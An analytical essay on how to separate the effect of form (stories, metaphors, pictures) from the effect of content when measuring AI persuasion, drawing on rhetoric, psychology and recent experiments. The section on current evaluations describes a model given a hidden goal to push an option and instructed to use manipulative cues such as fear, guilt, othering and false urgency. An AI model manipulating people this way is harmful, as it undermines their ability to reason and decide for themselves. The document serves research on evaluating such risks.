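# Measuring persuasion by story, metaphor and image in AI outputs

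## What it means to persuade without arguing

Non-propositional persuasion is a change in what people believe, feel or do that comes from how a message presents its claims, with the claims themselves held constant. Its usual devices are stories, metaphors, vivid descriptions and pictures. Teachers of rhetoric have studied these since antiquity, and psychologists and advertisers have run experiments on them for decades. AI systems now write and illustrate persuasive messages on demand. To measure how persuasive these systems are, researchers have to work out how much of a change in opinion came from the reasons and how much from the presentation, which requires definitions they can apply in experiments.

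### Proposition, argument, persuasion

A proposition is content that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) adds that people can share one. Two residents who believe that a road is dangerous believe the same thing, even if they would word it differently. Philosophers dispute whether propositions exist and what they consist of, but these disputes matter little for measuring persuasion. For that purpose, the important features of a proposition are that it can serve as a premise or a conclusion and that a reader can accept, doubt or check it. A claim is a proposition that a message puts forward.

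In an argument, some propositions (the premises) support another (the conclusion). The support can be airtight, or it can just make the conclusion more probable or more acceptable. Many everyday arguments justify a course of action. *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls these arguments practical and calls those that support a statement of fact theoretical.

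Persuasion is broader than argument. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines it as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, where an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue. Because this definition doesn't mention reasons, it covers someone who comes to like a political candidate because of her positions as well as someone who comes to like her because the music in a commercial was pleasant. For AI outputs, it makes sense to include changes in belief and behaviour too.

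A working test for non-propositional persuasion is to keep the claims the same, change the form, and see whether the outcome changes. Influence that this test detects is not necessarily wrong, or even irrational.

### One road closure, four messages

Take an invented case. A town is debating whether to close Weir Road to cars, and both sides accept three claims about the plan: collisions would fall from 12 to 7 a year, the work would cost £200,000, and some journeys would take four minutes longer. A campaigner for the closure could write a plain argument:

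> Closing Weir Road to cars would cut collisions from 12 a year to 7. It would cost £200,000 and make some journeys four minutes longer. Preventing those collisions is worth the money and the delay, so the council should close the road.

The figures alone don't settle the matter. The argument also needs the value judgement in the last sentence, so every other version has to keep that judgement and the recommendation too. Here is a resident's story:

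> In March I heard brakes outside the bakery and ran out. My neighbour Ruth was sitting on the kerb with one shoe on, holding her wrist. Closing Weir Road to cars would cut collisions from 12 a year to 7. It would cost £200,000, and some journeys, mine included, would take four minutes longer. Preventing those collisions is worth the money and the extra time, so the council should close the road.

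For the metaphor, the campaigner returns to the plain argument and puts one sentence in front of it:

> Weir Road is an artery of this town, and it is bleeding.

In the picture version, the campaigner leaves the plain argument unchanged and prints a photograph beside it of two children cycling down the middle of a sunny, empty street.

Suppose residents then rate their support for the closure from 0 to 100. Those who read nothing average 50, those who read the plain argument average 56, and those who read the story average 60. (These numbers are invented too.) Two differences matter:

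- content effect = plain argument − no message = 56 − 50 = 6 percentage points
- form effect = story − plain argument = 60 − 56 = 4 percentage points

The two add up to the story's total effect of 10 points. Comparing the story with no message would show only that total. A form effect can also be negative. Readers who find the detail of Ruth's missing shoe too sentimental may support the plan less than they would have after reading the plain argument.

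An obvious objection to the 4 points is that the story doesn't convey quite the same claims as the plain argument. Readers learn only from the story that a pedestrian got hurt in March. This is a good objection, and versions of it are very old.

### Aristotle and the sophist

Aristotle opens his discussion of style in Book III of the *Rhetoric* with some reluctance. He thinks that, in fairness, speakers should argue only from the bare facts, and he notes that nobody uses fine language to teach geometry. But he accepts that style affects the result, which he blames on the defects of audiences, and that it also affects how well people understand what they hear. If the story of Ruth moves readers only because it helps them understand what a collision is, the test still registers a form effect, even though readers haven't accepted any claim without noticing it.

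Aristotle also argues that one term can be more like a thing than another and set it more intimately before our eyes, and that two terms show the same thing in different lights. He is disputing the sophist Bryson, who held that there is no such thing as foul language because the meaning stays the same whatever words a speaker picks. Aristotle prefers "rosy-fingered morn" to "red-fingered morn", and notes that Orestes can be called a "mother-slayer" or his "father's avenger". The poet Simonides declined to write odes to half-asses when he was offered a small fee to celebrate a victory in the mule race, but for a larger fee he called the mules daughters of storm-footed steeds.

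The two descriptions of dawn make nearly the same claim in different words. The two descriptions of Orestes are both true, but they make different claims, that he killed his mother and that he avenged his father. Simonides also switched from one true fact about mules to another. An experimenter who treated all three pairs as differences in wording alone would credit style with effects that came from the choice of facts.

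Aristotle most admires phrases that make hearers see things, and he says speakers can create them by representing things as active. Calling a good man "four-square" is a metaphor, but it doesn't show any activity. Homer shows activity when he describes a "remorseless" boulder bounding down to the valley, or spears stuck in the earth, still panting to feed on flesh. Aristotle also warns speakers to hide their art, because hearers who notice it suspect that the speaker has designs on them, as if someone were mixing their wine.

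Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who revived the study of argument for real audiences in *The New Rhetoric* (1958), called the corresponding effect "presence". Whatever a speaker dwells on fills the audience's attention and therefore seems more important. They illustrate it with an old Chinese story about a king who pities an ox on its way to sacrifice and orders a sheep killed in its place, because he can see the ox but not the sheep. The Weir Road story gives presence to Ruth but not to the four minutes. An opponent of the closure could reverse this without changing any of the numbers, by describing one father who reaches the nursery gate late, when his daughter is the last child in the room.

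### Whether a metaphor makes a claim of its own

One can list the extra facts in a story, but metaphors are harder because philosophers disagree about whether they convey any extra claims. This matters for the test, since if "artery" conveys further claims about the road, part of its effect is a content effect.

Davidson (1978) argues in *What Metaphors Mean* that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean, so it makes no further, hidden claim. "Weir Road is an artery" is a false sentence about a road. Everyone knows it is false, and the speaker uses it to make people notice things. Davidson thinks this use of metaphor is legitimate in science, philosophy and law, but he rejects the idea that it works through a second meaning.

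Several arguments support his view that metaphors carry no second meaning. If "artery" took on an extended meaning that covered busy roads, Weir Road would literally be an artery, and there would be no likeness to notice. The dead metaphor "He was burned up" now means only that he was very angry. If the living metaphor had carried a second meaning, the dead one should preserve it, but it no longer suggests fire in the eyes or smoke from the ears. Similes also prompt people to compare things, yet nobody thinks "the road is like an artery" has a hidden meaning.

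Davidson's last argument, the one most relevant to measurement, is that we can never finish writing out what a metaphor conveys because much of what it makes us notice is not propositional. If we show someone the drawing that can look like a duck or a rabbit and say "it's a duck", they may see a duck, but no proposition expresses what they now see. They could have known that the drawing can be seen both ways without seeing it either way. He extends the point to photographs, calling it a "bad question" to ask how many propositions one conveys.

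Davidson's chief target was Max Black, whose interaction view has hearers of "man is a wolf" apply the commonplaces about wolves to people. On this view, the metaphor emphasizes some features of its subject and plays down others by implying statements about the subject. Black agreed that a literal paraphrase falls short of the original, but he insisted that it loses cognitive content, in the form of insight, and not just charm. *More about metaphor* elaborates and defends the view. In his reply to Davidson, Black (1979) allowed that the attack would be useful even if it proved wrong, because how metaphors work was still a problem.

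Arteries carry something vital and a bleeding one is an emergency, so on the interaction view the Weir Road metaphor would imply that the town depends on the road and that the danger calls for immediate action. A traffic engineer could dispute the second statement by pointing out that the road had 12 collisions last year and 12 the year before. An opponent could use the first by saying that the council means to tie off the town's artery. The best evidence on Black's side seems to be that people contradict metaphors, reason from them and take them back, as they do with claims.

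Elisabeth Camp, in *Showing, Telling and Seeing* (2008), accepts much of Davidson's description but rejects his conclusion. "Juliet is the sun" offers a perspective in which Juliet's beauty, her uniqueness and the warmth she brings Romeo stand out. Some theorists infer from such effects that the speaker means no propositional content. Camp answers that a speaker can offer the perspective and also make a claim that others can assess. In her earlier paper *Metaphor and That Certain 'Je Ne Sais Quoi'* (2006), she describes philosophers as tending towards one of two extremes, holding either that metaphors do something different in kind from literal speech or that any genuine content they have can in principle be put literally. Hills, in *Problems of Paraphrase* (2008), argues that many metaphors can be paraphrased in the spirit in which the speaker offered them, though he concedes that paraphrase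 is notoriously open-ended. Davidson may have changed his view, since his later essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) leans towards explaining metaphor by what the speaker means, which would allow for some metaphorical content.

### Why implied claims have to count

An experimenter doesn't need to settle this dispute, because Davidson grants that what a metaphor makes us notice is sometimes propositional, and that fairly plain words can then usually state it. The experimenter can include that content in the plain version. The form effect should then capture whatever can't be stated plainly, whether we call it insight, as Black does, or seeing-as, as Davidson does.

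The test therefore has to compare everything that readers take a message to claim, whether stated or implied. Counting only the stated claims would make form look stronger than it is. For example, "Weir Road is an artery, and it is bleeding" adds no statistics to the message, but if most readers come away believing that collisions are getting worse, they have learned something from it that was not in the plain version. Counting every association a critic can find would also be a mistake, because some "implied claim" could then explain any difference in outcome, and the form effect would disappear by definition.

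One reasonable way to decide which claims a message makes is to ask readers to state them in their own words, then keep those that many readers mention and that someone could sensibly deny. Researchers can then either add any missing claims to the plain version or edit them out of the other version. For the story of Ruth, the plain argument would gain a sentence such as "In March a pedestrian was hurt there." If the amended argument averages 58 where the old one averaged 56, the form effect of the story drops from 4 points to 2, and the other 2 points are due to the added fact.

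This repair has a drawback. Black complained that a literal paraphrase says too much and puts the emphasis in the wrong place. "The danger on Weir Road is urgent" is blunter than the bleeding artery metaphor, so it may persuade some readers more than the hint did and provoke others into objecting. The amended comparison is fairer than the first one, but it still doesn't fully isolate the metaphor's effect.

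Pictures need the same treatment. Davidson is surely right that nobody can count the propositions in a photograph, but viewers can still say what they took the picture of the cyclists to show. If many of them say that children will play in the closed road, their answer is a forecast that can be wrong.

### What decides whether people weigh the arguments

Form doesn't affect everyone equally, and the elaboration likelihood model is the best-known explanation. The psychologists Petty and Cacioppo developed it after persuasion studies had produced conflicting results. Expert speakers, for example, increased persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in a few. Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of a variable like expertise depends on how much the audience is thinking.

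In the elaboration likelihood model, elaboration is the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to an issue, by testing the arguments against what they already know, drawing inferences and adding their own thoughts. Elaboration runs along a continuum. Near the top, people take the central route, and their attitudes follow from their judgment of the arguments. Near the bottom, they take the peripheral route, where a cue changes their attitude without any such judgment. The cue may be an attractive speaker, a pleasant feeling or a rule of thumb like "experts are usually right". Some psychologists think a single process underlies both routes.

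Where a person falls on the continuum depends on motivation and ability. Motivation rises with personal relevance, a sense of responsibility for the outcome and a general taste for thinking things through. Prior knowledge raises ability, while distraction and hard-to-follow text lower it. Someone who lives on Weir Road and has a free evening is likely to have both motivation and ability. A commuter who drives down the road daily but skims the leaflet on a crowded platform has the motivation without the ability, and may rely on cues. As scrutiny declines, cues matter relatively more. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, guide behaviour better and are more resistant to counterarguments, so two messages that each gain 10 points on the day could have quite different effects a month later.

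Pictures can persuade by the central route and arguments by the peripheral route, so the peripheral route is not the same as non-propositional persuasion. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement in which a man and a woman ride through majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to prefer the brand. For smokers over fifty who worry about their health, the reasons can work as arguments if they deal with health. For teenage smokers who care how the brand makes them look, the rugged picture is relevant information and can persuade by the central route. Older non-smokers may just enjoy the scenery. Teenage non-smokers may be impressed that there are twenty reasons without weighing any of them, so that the list works as a peripheral cue.

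Petty and Cacioppo support this with an experiment by Snyder and DeBono (1985), which compared advertisements that sold an image with ones that sold the product's qualities. One pair used the same picture of a couple drinking coffee by candlelight, but one slogan promised a cozy evening and the other described a blend of coffee, chocolate and mint. People who closely monitor the impression they make were willing to pay more for products after seeing the image advertisements, while people who monitor it less would pay more after seeing the factual ones. Petty and Cacioppo place both groups on the central route because both judged the product by what mattered to them.

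A device can also change how much readers think, or bias their thinking. The story of Ruth on the kerb might get a bored reader to study the collision figures properly and be persuaded by them. If the figures had been weak, the same extra attention would have hurt the campaign. The story might instead bring to mind only thoughts that favour closure, or it might leave the reader with a warm feeling about the campaigner and no thoughts about the road at all. Each of these could produce the same 2 points.

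## What current evaluations of AI persuasion measure

Most evaluations of AI persuasion measure a total effect, like the 10 points for the Weir Road story. Some evaluators also count things in the text, usually manipulative tactics or factual claims, and check whether the counts correlate with changes in opinion. The large studies mostly point to facts as a major source of the effect. It is much harder to learn about form from these studies, because the researchers didn't hold the claims fixed while changing the presentation.

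### Counting manipulative tactics

In *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (April 2024), Anthropic asked people to rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading a short written argument for it. The argument's score was the change in their ratings. Such scores can rank models, but an argument that persuades with evidence can get the same score as one that persuades with a touching anecdote.

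In *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI*, published the same year, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues at Google DeepMind treated manipulation as the part of persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning. On this view, evaluators should look for harm in how a model influences people as well as in the results, since an attempt to manipulate someone can fail.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) applied that framework in an experiment that tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to split money between two invented funds, or on which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then read one-sided flip cards. The rest chatted for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal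 of pushing one option. The researchers either also instructed the model to use manipulative cues ("explicit steering") or gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone ("non-explicit steering").

Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again and got a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy as the odds that people changed their beliefs or acted, relative to those who had read the cards. They measured propensity as the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight cues:

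- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning (casting some group as outsiders or running it down)
- making people doubt their environment
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model scored the responses. Akbulut and colleagues checked its quality with 5,401 annotations, mostly from crowd-workers, and applied it only to the policy conversations because they had validated it on that topic. It found cues in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without. Cues were more frequent when another model played the user than in conversations with real people, so an evaluation without human participants could misjudge how often a model uses them.

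Propensity was a poor guide to efficacy. In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues but made no significant difference to beliefs or behaviour, though both versions of the model outperformed the flip cards. Steering did strengthen more people's existing beliefs in the finance experiments and reverse more people's beliefs in the health ones.

Results for individual cues were also mixed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while othering and doubts about the environment were associated with more. These are correlations within conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of tests. It also seems quite possible that the model appealed to fear when a participant wasn't changing their mind, in which case the participant's resistance would have led to the cue.

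The eight cues don't include story, metaphor or imagery. The story about Ruth might get no label at all, or a strict judge might call it an appeal to fear. A judge could also mistake "It is bleeding" for false urgency. The experiment couldn't have included the photograph of the cyclists, because Akbulut and colleagues tested only text. They picked the cues after asking outside experts which ones mattered most for people's ability to deliberate, and didn't aim to cover all of rhetoric. But the results also appear in Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, and companies use such reports to compare their models with risk thresholds. A low cue rate in that report doesn't measure how well the model tells stories.

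The flip cards hint, by accident, that form affects persuasion. The policy cards summarised opinions that supposedly came from search results, the finance cards gave the views of analysts, and the health cards showed reviews from an invented focus group. The health cards were unusually persuasive, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more than the other formats did. A review by someone who took the supplement is close to a very short story. However, the health cards also differed from the others in topic and in every claim they made, so their format may not explain the result.

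### Claims per conversation

Evaluations can count facts instead of tactics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants answered three questions about a position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that argued for the position, and answered the questions again. A control group chatted about a harmless topic such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final opinions.

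Conversations averaged nine minutes. Those with GPT-4o shifted people's views about 3 percentage points more than a 200-word message from the same model. A smaller 2025 study by Argyle and colleagues had not found this advantage.

Each model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as it could. Six others each added a strategy, and a "mega" prompt described all the strategies and let the model choose. The table compares the other seven prompts with the basic one. The claim counts are averages per conversation, and the ranges cover four rounds of data: two chats in the first study and one in each of the other two.

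| Prompt | Effect relative to basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 | 8.0 to 21.8 |
| Mega | +1.37 | 3.4 to 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.26 | 3.9 to 12.8 |
| Social norms | +0.04 | 3.3 to 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | 2.2 to 6.9 |
| Basic | 0 | 1.6 to 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 | 0.9 to 2.5 |

Moral reframing ties the position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing starts by drawing out the listener's views. The storytelling figure has a standard error of 0.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss to a gain of about half a point.

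Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the conversations. Its claim counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. A conversation's claim density is the number of such claims it contains. This measure excludes value judgements, such as whether fewer collisions on Weir Road are worth £200,000, and gives every fact the same weight.

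Prompts that produced more claims persuaded people more, by about 0.30 percentage points per extra claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be very weak or almost perfect.

The rate of 0.30 points per claim also doesn't always hold. In the third study, the information prompt added about 17.5 claims to the average conversation. At 0.30 points each, these should have added 5.2 points, but the actual gain was 2.8, so returns probably diminish as the number of claims grows. In the same study, conversations using the norms prompt contained nearly three times as many claims as those using the basic prompt but were slightly less persuasive. Presumably the content of the claims matters too. A statistic about how many neighbours support a policy is as easy to fact-check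 as one about what the policy would achieve, but it may be less persuasive to someone who wants to know whether the policy works.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and this "reward model" picked the one with the highest predicted effect. With two open Llama models, the procedure increased persuasion by 2.32 points. It also increased the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation, although the reward model selected for attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues take this increase as further evidence that information drives persuasion.

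The direction fits their explanation, but the size doesn't fit very well. If each claim adds 0.30 points, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Even if each claim added three times as much in these fairly fact-poor conversations, the extra claims would account for less than half of the gain. The reward model must have selected for something else as well. It may have picked replies with better facts, since participants also reported learning more, or replies that were warmer or more vivid, but a count of claims can't distinguish these possibilities.

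Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all conditions in the three studies. For models post-trained by their developers (post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text), the figure is 75%. Claim density is therefore the best single predictor so far, but this leaves considerable room for other factors, including form.

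### Slowing the model down

If models persuade by supplying lots of facts, they should lose their advantage when they have to write less. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. AI systems with the information prompt beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points. They still won by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place.

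The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took around a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

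This is good evidence that volume matters, but the limit reduced more than the number of claims. Replies averaging 55 words leave little room for a story or an extended comparison. Even the short message about Ruth is 72 words long. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points each. Ratings fell more on the informational items, as the researchers' account predicts, but the other drops are not trivial.

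Two further analyses suggest that claims matter more than length. In a model that included both, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density on a logarithmic scale explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. An increase from 5 claims to 10 is the same size on that scale as one from 20 to 40, which fits the diminishing returns in the earlier study.

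People may not have been weighing all this evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their 2026 data whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims raise the chance that one of them will persuade, or whether people simply take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The cigarette advertisement with twenty reasons that nobody weighs is an example of the last possibility. The number of accurate claims also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. This report counts extra claims as content under all three explanations, so even a large content effect can come from people who barely think about the content.

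The same experiments provide some evidence on stories told by humans. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, perhaps to suit the person they were talking to, and the 71% figure combines storytelling with two quite different strategies.

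Asking participants what persuaded them doesn't help much either. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, the AI raised giving by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. Its prompt told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms in the questionnaire, including information and emotional activation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything.

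### Taking facts away and asking for more

A more direct approach is to forbid a chatbot from using facts and measure how much it still persuades. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) did this in experiments on the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between two candidates from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI that supported one of them.

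In Canada, an AI that supported Mark Carney shifted preferences by 4.55 points with its usual strategy and by 2.01 points without facts. For Pierre Poilievre, the shifts were 5.15 and 2.51 points. In Poland, they were 5.24 and 1.90 points for Rafał Trzaskowski, and 5.17 and 0.40 points for Karol Nawrocki, though the 0.40-point shift is not distinguishable from zero. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki AI pushed Nawrocki's supporters 3.29 points towards Trzaskowski.

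So between 8% and 49% of the shift remained. There are several problems with attributing this remainder to form.

First, the prompt barred facts, evidence and reason-based strategies, so it removed much of the argument as well as the data. Second, a model can still make claims without citing facts, such as "A prime minister should put working families first". Third, these are changes from before to after, with no control group's change subtracted. As Nature Asia (2025) pointed out, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so some may have shifted their answers to oblige.

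The drop is just as hard to interpret as the remainder. Facts and form may work together. If Ruth's accident made people take the collision figures seriously, removing the figures would also remove part of the story's effect. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) raise another plausible objection in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which is that a model told to avoid facts may perform worse in general.

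Chen and colleagues tested the opposite instruction by giving newer models the information prompt that had worked so well in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people, on a $15 minimum wage in the US and on whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for lower in-state college fees. They measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side afterwards, relative to a placebo group. A point here is therefore one percent of people, and isn't comparable with a point on an attitude scale.

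With the information prompt instead of a plain one, the gain fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 for GPT-4.1 and from 20.4 to 11.0 for GPT-5. It rose from 17.4 to 20.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 10.4 to 13.7 for Grok 4. The decreases for GPT look more reliable than the increases for Claude and Grok. Claude's increase of 2.9 points is the difference between two estimates that each have a standard error above 5 points, and in the first experiment an earlier Claude model's increase was only 0.7. On average across all the models, there was no sign that the information prompt helped.

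To find out why, Chen and colleagues had one language model read batches of conversations from contrasting conditions and propose strategies that might explain the differences. Another model then rated all 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of the ten resulting strategies. Using sources, evidence and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Each extra rating point went with a change of 0.007 on a five-point attitude scale, and the uncertainty interval included zero. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person sign a petition, had the strongest association, at 0.379 points per rating point.

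That second number deserves some suspicion, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone it is already persuading. The call to action may therefore be a result of persuasion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and don't treat the associations as causal. The null result for evidence calls for the same caution, because a chatbot might use evidence most when people resist its argument.

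Chen and colleagues set out to let strategies emerge from the data, but none of the ten strategies is storytelling, metaphor or vivid description. This may be partly because they looked for differences between models and between prompts, an approach that could easily miss a device all the models used about equally. For example, if every chatbot called the minimum wage a floor, that metaphor would not show up as a reason one of them did better.

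### What the storytelling prompt tested

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* contrasted chatbots that give facts with less persuasive ones "that tell good stories". This is a fair description of the prompts in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Models with the information prompt beat models with the storytelling prompt by about 2.3 percentage points, so a campaigner choosing between the two prompts for those models should have picked information. But the comparison can't show whether a story adds anything to a given set of facts.

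The storytelling prompt told the model to open with a short personal story, add emotional details, invite the listener to share similar experiences and weave in relevant facts. The information prompt told the model to use analogies to make abstract ideas concrete. The storytelling conversations therefore included some facts, and the information conversations included something close to metaphor as well as facts.

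The prompt asked for a story about someone the model had recently spoken to online, so the model had to invent an acquaintance. Participants had read in the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, so some may have found it strange for a chatbot to describe such a conversation. A story with a more believable narrator might have been more persuasive.

The number of claims changed along with the prompt. The table shows the four rounds separately, using figures from the supplement to the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. The last column is a rough calculation that subtracts 0.30 points for each extra claim.

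| Round | Claims, basic prompt | Claims, storytelling prompt | Effect of storytelling (pp) | Effect after subtracting extra claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first chat | 2.38 | 2.49 | −0.64 | −0.7 |
| Study 1, second chat | 1.56 | 2.21 | +0.75 | +0.6 |
| Study 2 | 3.41 | 3.54 | +0.32 | +0.3 |
| Study 3 | 4.33 | 6.90 | −0.80 | −1.6 |

None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own. They vary slightly more than chance would predict, so stories may increase persuasion for some topics or models and reduce it for others, even though the average effect is −0.02.

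The third study shows how much the claim count can matter. Storytelling models made 2.57 more claims per conversation than models with the basic prompt, yet persuaded people slightly less. If each extra claim added 0.30 points, the storytelling itself reduced persuasion by about 1.6 points, twice the reduction in the raw comparison. But 0.30 is an average over very different prompts, and in the same study the information prompt gained only about 0.16 points per extra claim. At that rate, the reduction from storytelling would be 1.2 points. The adjustment also attributes to storytelling the effects of everything else the prompt asked for, such as the invitation to share experiences and the invented acquaintance.

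In the first chat of study 1 and in study 2, the two prompts produced almost the same number of claims, but this doesn't make the test fair, because the claims could be quite different. One position in study 1 was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. A model that argues for this through the story of one pensioner's damp flat will probably mention insulation and heating bills, while a model that doesn't use a story might cite national emissions and the price of wind power. Both could make exactly three claims. Aristotle's two descriptions of Orestes also make one claim each, though the claims differ.

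## How stories change beliefs

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a chatbot to use stories made no difference, on average, to how much it persuaded people. The leading theory of how stories persuade predicts a gain. It is based on narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, with attention, feeling and mental imagery focused on its events. According to the theory, absorbed readers raise fewer objections and so end up with beliefs that fit the story. There is good evidence that absorption is correlated with such beliefs, but much weaker evidence that a story persuades better than a plain message with the same content.

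### From scene to belief

*Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field, defines stories by their characters, events over time, and causal links between those events. The Weir Road story narrowly meets this definition, since it has two characters and readers can work out that a vehicle probably hit Ruth.

In 1993 the psychologist Richard Gerrig compared the reader of a story to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back a little changed. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) turned this comparison into a theory and a questionnaire.

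The process starts when readers picture a scene, which in the Weir Road story includes a bakery, a kerb and a woman with one shoe on. Picturing an event may make reading about it a little like living through it, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. Green and Appel concede that this step has been tested less than its role in the theory would suggest. In one experiment they describe, people who had practised forming vivid images became more absorbed in a story, and behaved more helpfully afterwards, than people who read it as they would for leisure.

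Attention then narrows to the story, so an absorbed reader stays focused on Ruth on the kerb. Green and Brock contrast this with elaboration, in which a reader keeps comparing the message with other things they know, for example by asking whether Weir Road is any worse than the next street. Later research suggests the contrast is less sharp. People's attention to a film rises and falls with the suspense, and a 2023 study by Tchernev and colleagues found that more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Personal memories that fit the story may strengthen its effect, while memories that contradict it can make the reader critical again.

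Readers respond emotionally to the characters. They may be frightened for a character, or angry at a choice that the character is happy with. Changes of feeling during a story, such as fear giving way to relief, seem to keep readers absorbed.

The next step, and the most important for persuasion, is a drop in counterarguing (producing objections to a message while taking it in). Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that people believe what they read by default and must make an effort to disbelieve it. Absorbed readers may have little attention left for that effort, and they may not want to spoil the story by stopping to object. Many stories also leave their conclusions unstated, so readers have no obvious sentence to disagree with.

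Finally, readers readily generalise from the events. Strange and Leung (1999) gave people a story about a student who drops out of high school and told some of them that the case wasn't typical. The story still influenced what those readers believed about why students drop out. There are limits, though, since viewers of a political drama may absorb its view of politics but don't start believing that its fictional president is in office.

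### Murder at the mall

To test the theory, Green and Brock wrote 15 statements to measure absorption. Readers rated each one on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "very much", giving totals from 15 to 105. Some statements are about imagery ("I could easily picture the events in it taking place") and some are about attention, such as whether the reader's mind wandered. Others cover emotion, wanting to know the ending, and imagining other ways the story could have turned out. Four are about how vividly the reader pictured particular characters.

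The main story was "Murder at the Mall", nine pages adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A college student takes her little sister Katie to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Green and Brock also wrote a tame version of the same length, in which a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle. Readers of the murder story averaged 74 on the scale and readers of the tame version averaged 62, so the scale detects differences between stories.

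In the first experiment, 97 undergraduates read the murder story. Half saw it laid out as a newspaper report and half as a short story in a literary magazine. They then answered questions about issues that are relevant to the events but that Nuland never argues about, such as whether psychiatric patients should be free to go out unsupervised. Green and Brock compared the answers of the more absorbed half of the readers with those of the less absorbed half. Two further experiments, with 69 and 274 people, repeated the comparison.

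The table shows how much more strongly the absorbed readers held each belief, with the differences converted to percentage points of the agree–disagree scale.

| Belief that fits the story | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients should have less freedom | 7.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| The world is unjust | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Crime doesn't pay | 2.4 | 18.1 | 9.3 |

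Several of these differences could be chance on their own, but when the experiments are combined, the differences for all three beliefs are statistically significant. Absorbed readers also thought stabbings were more common. The result for injustice deserves the least weight, because the two questions behind it were weakly related.

The newspaper and magazine versions were equally absorbing and had about the same effect on beliefs, so readers who know that Katie is fictional can apparently still become more worried about malls.

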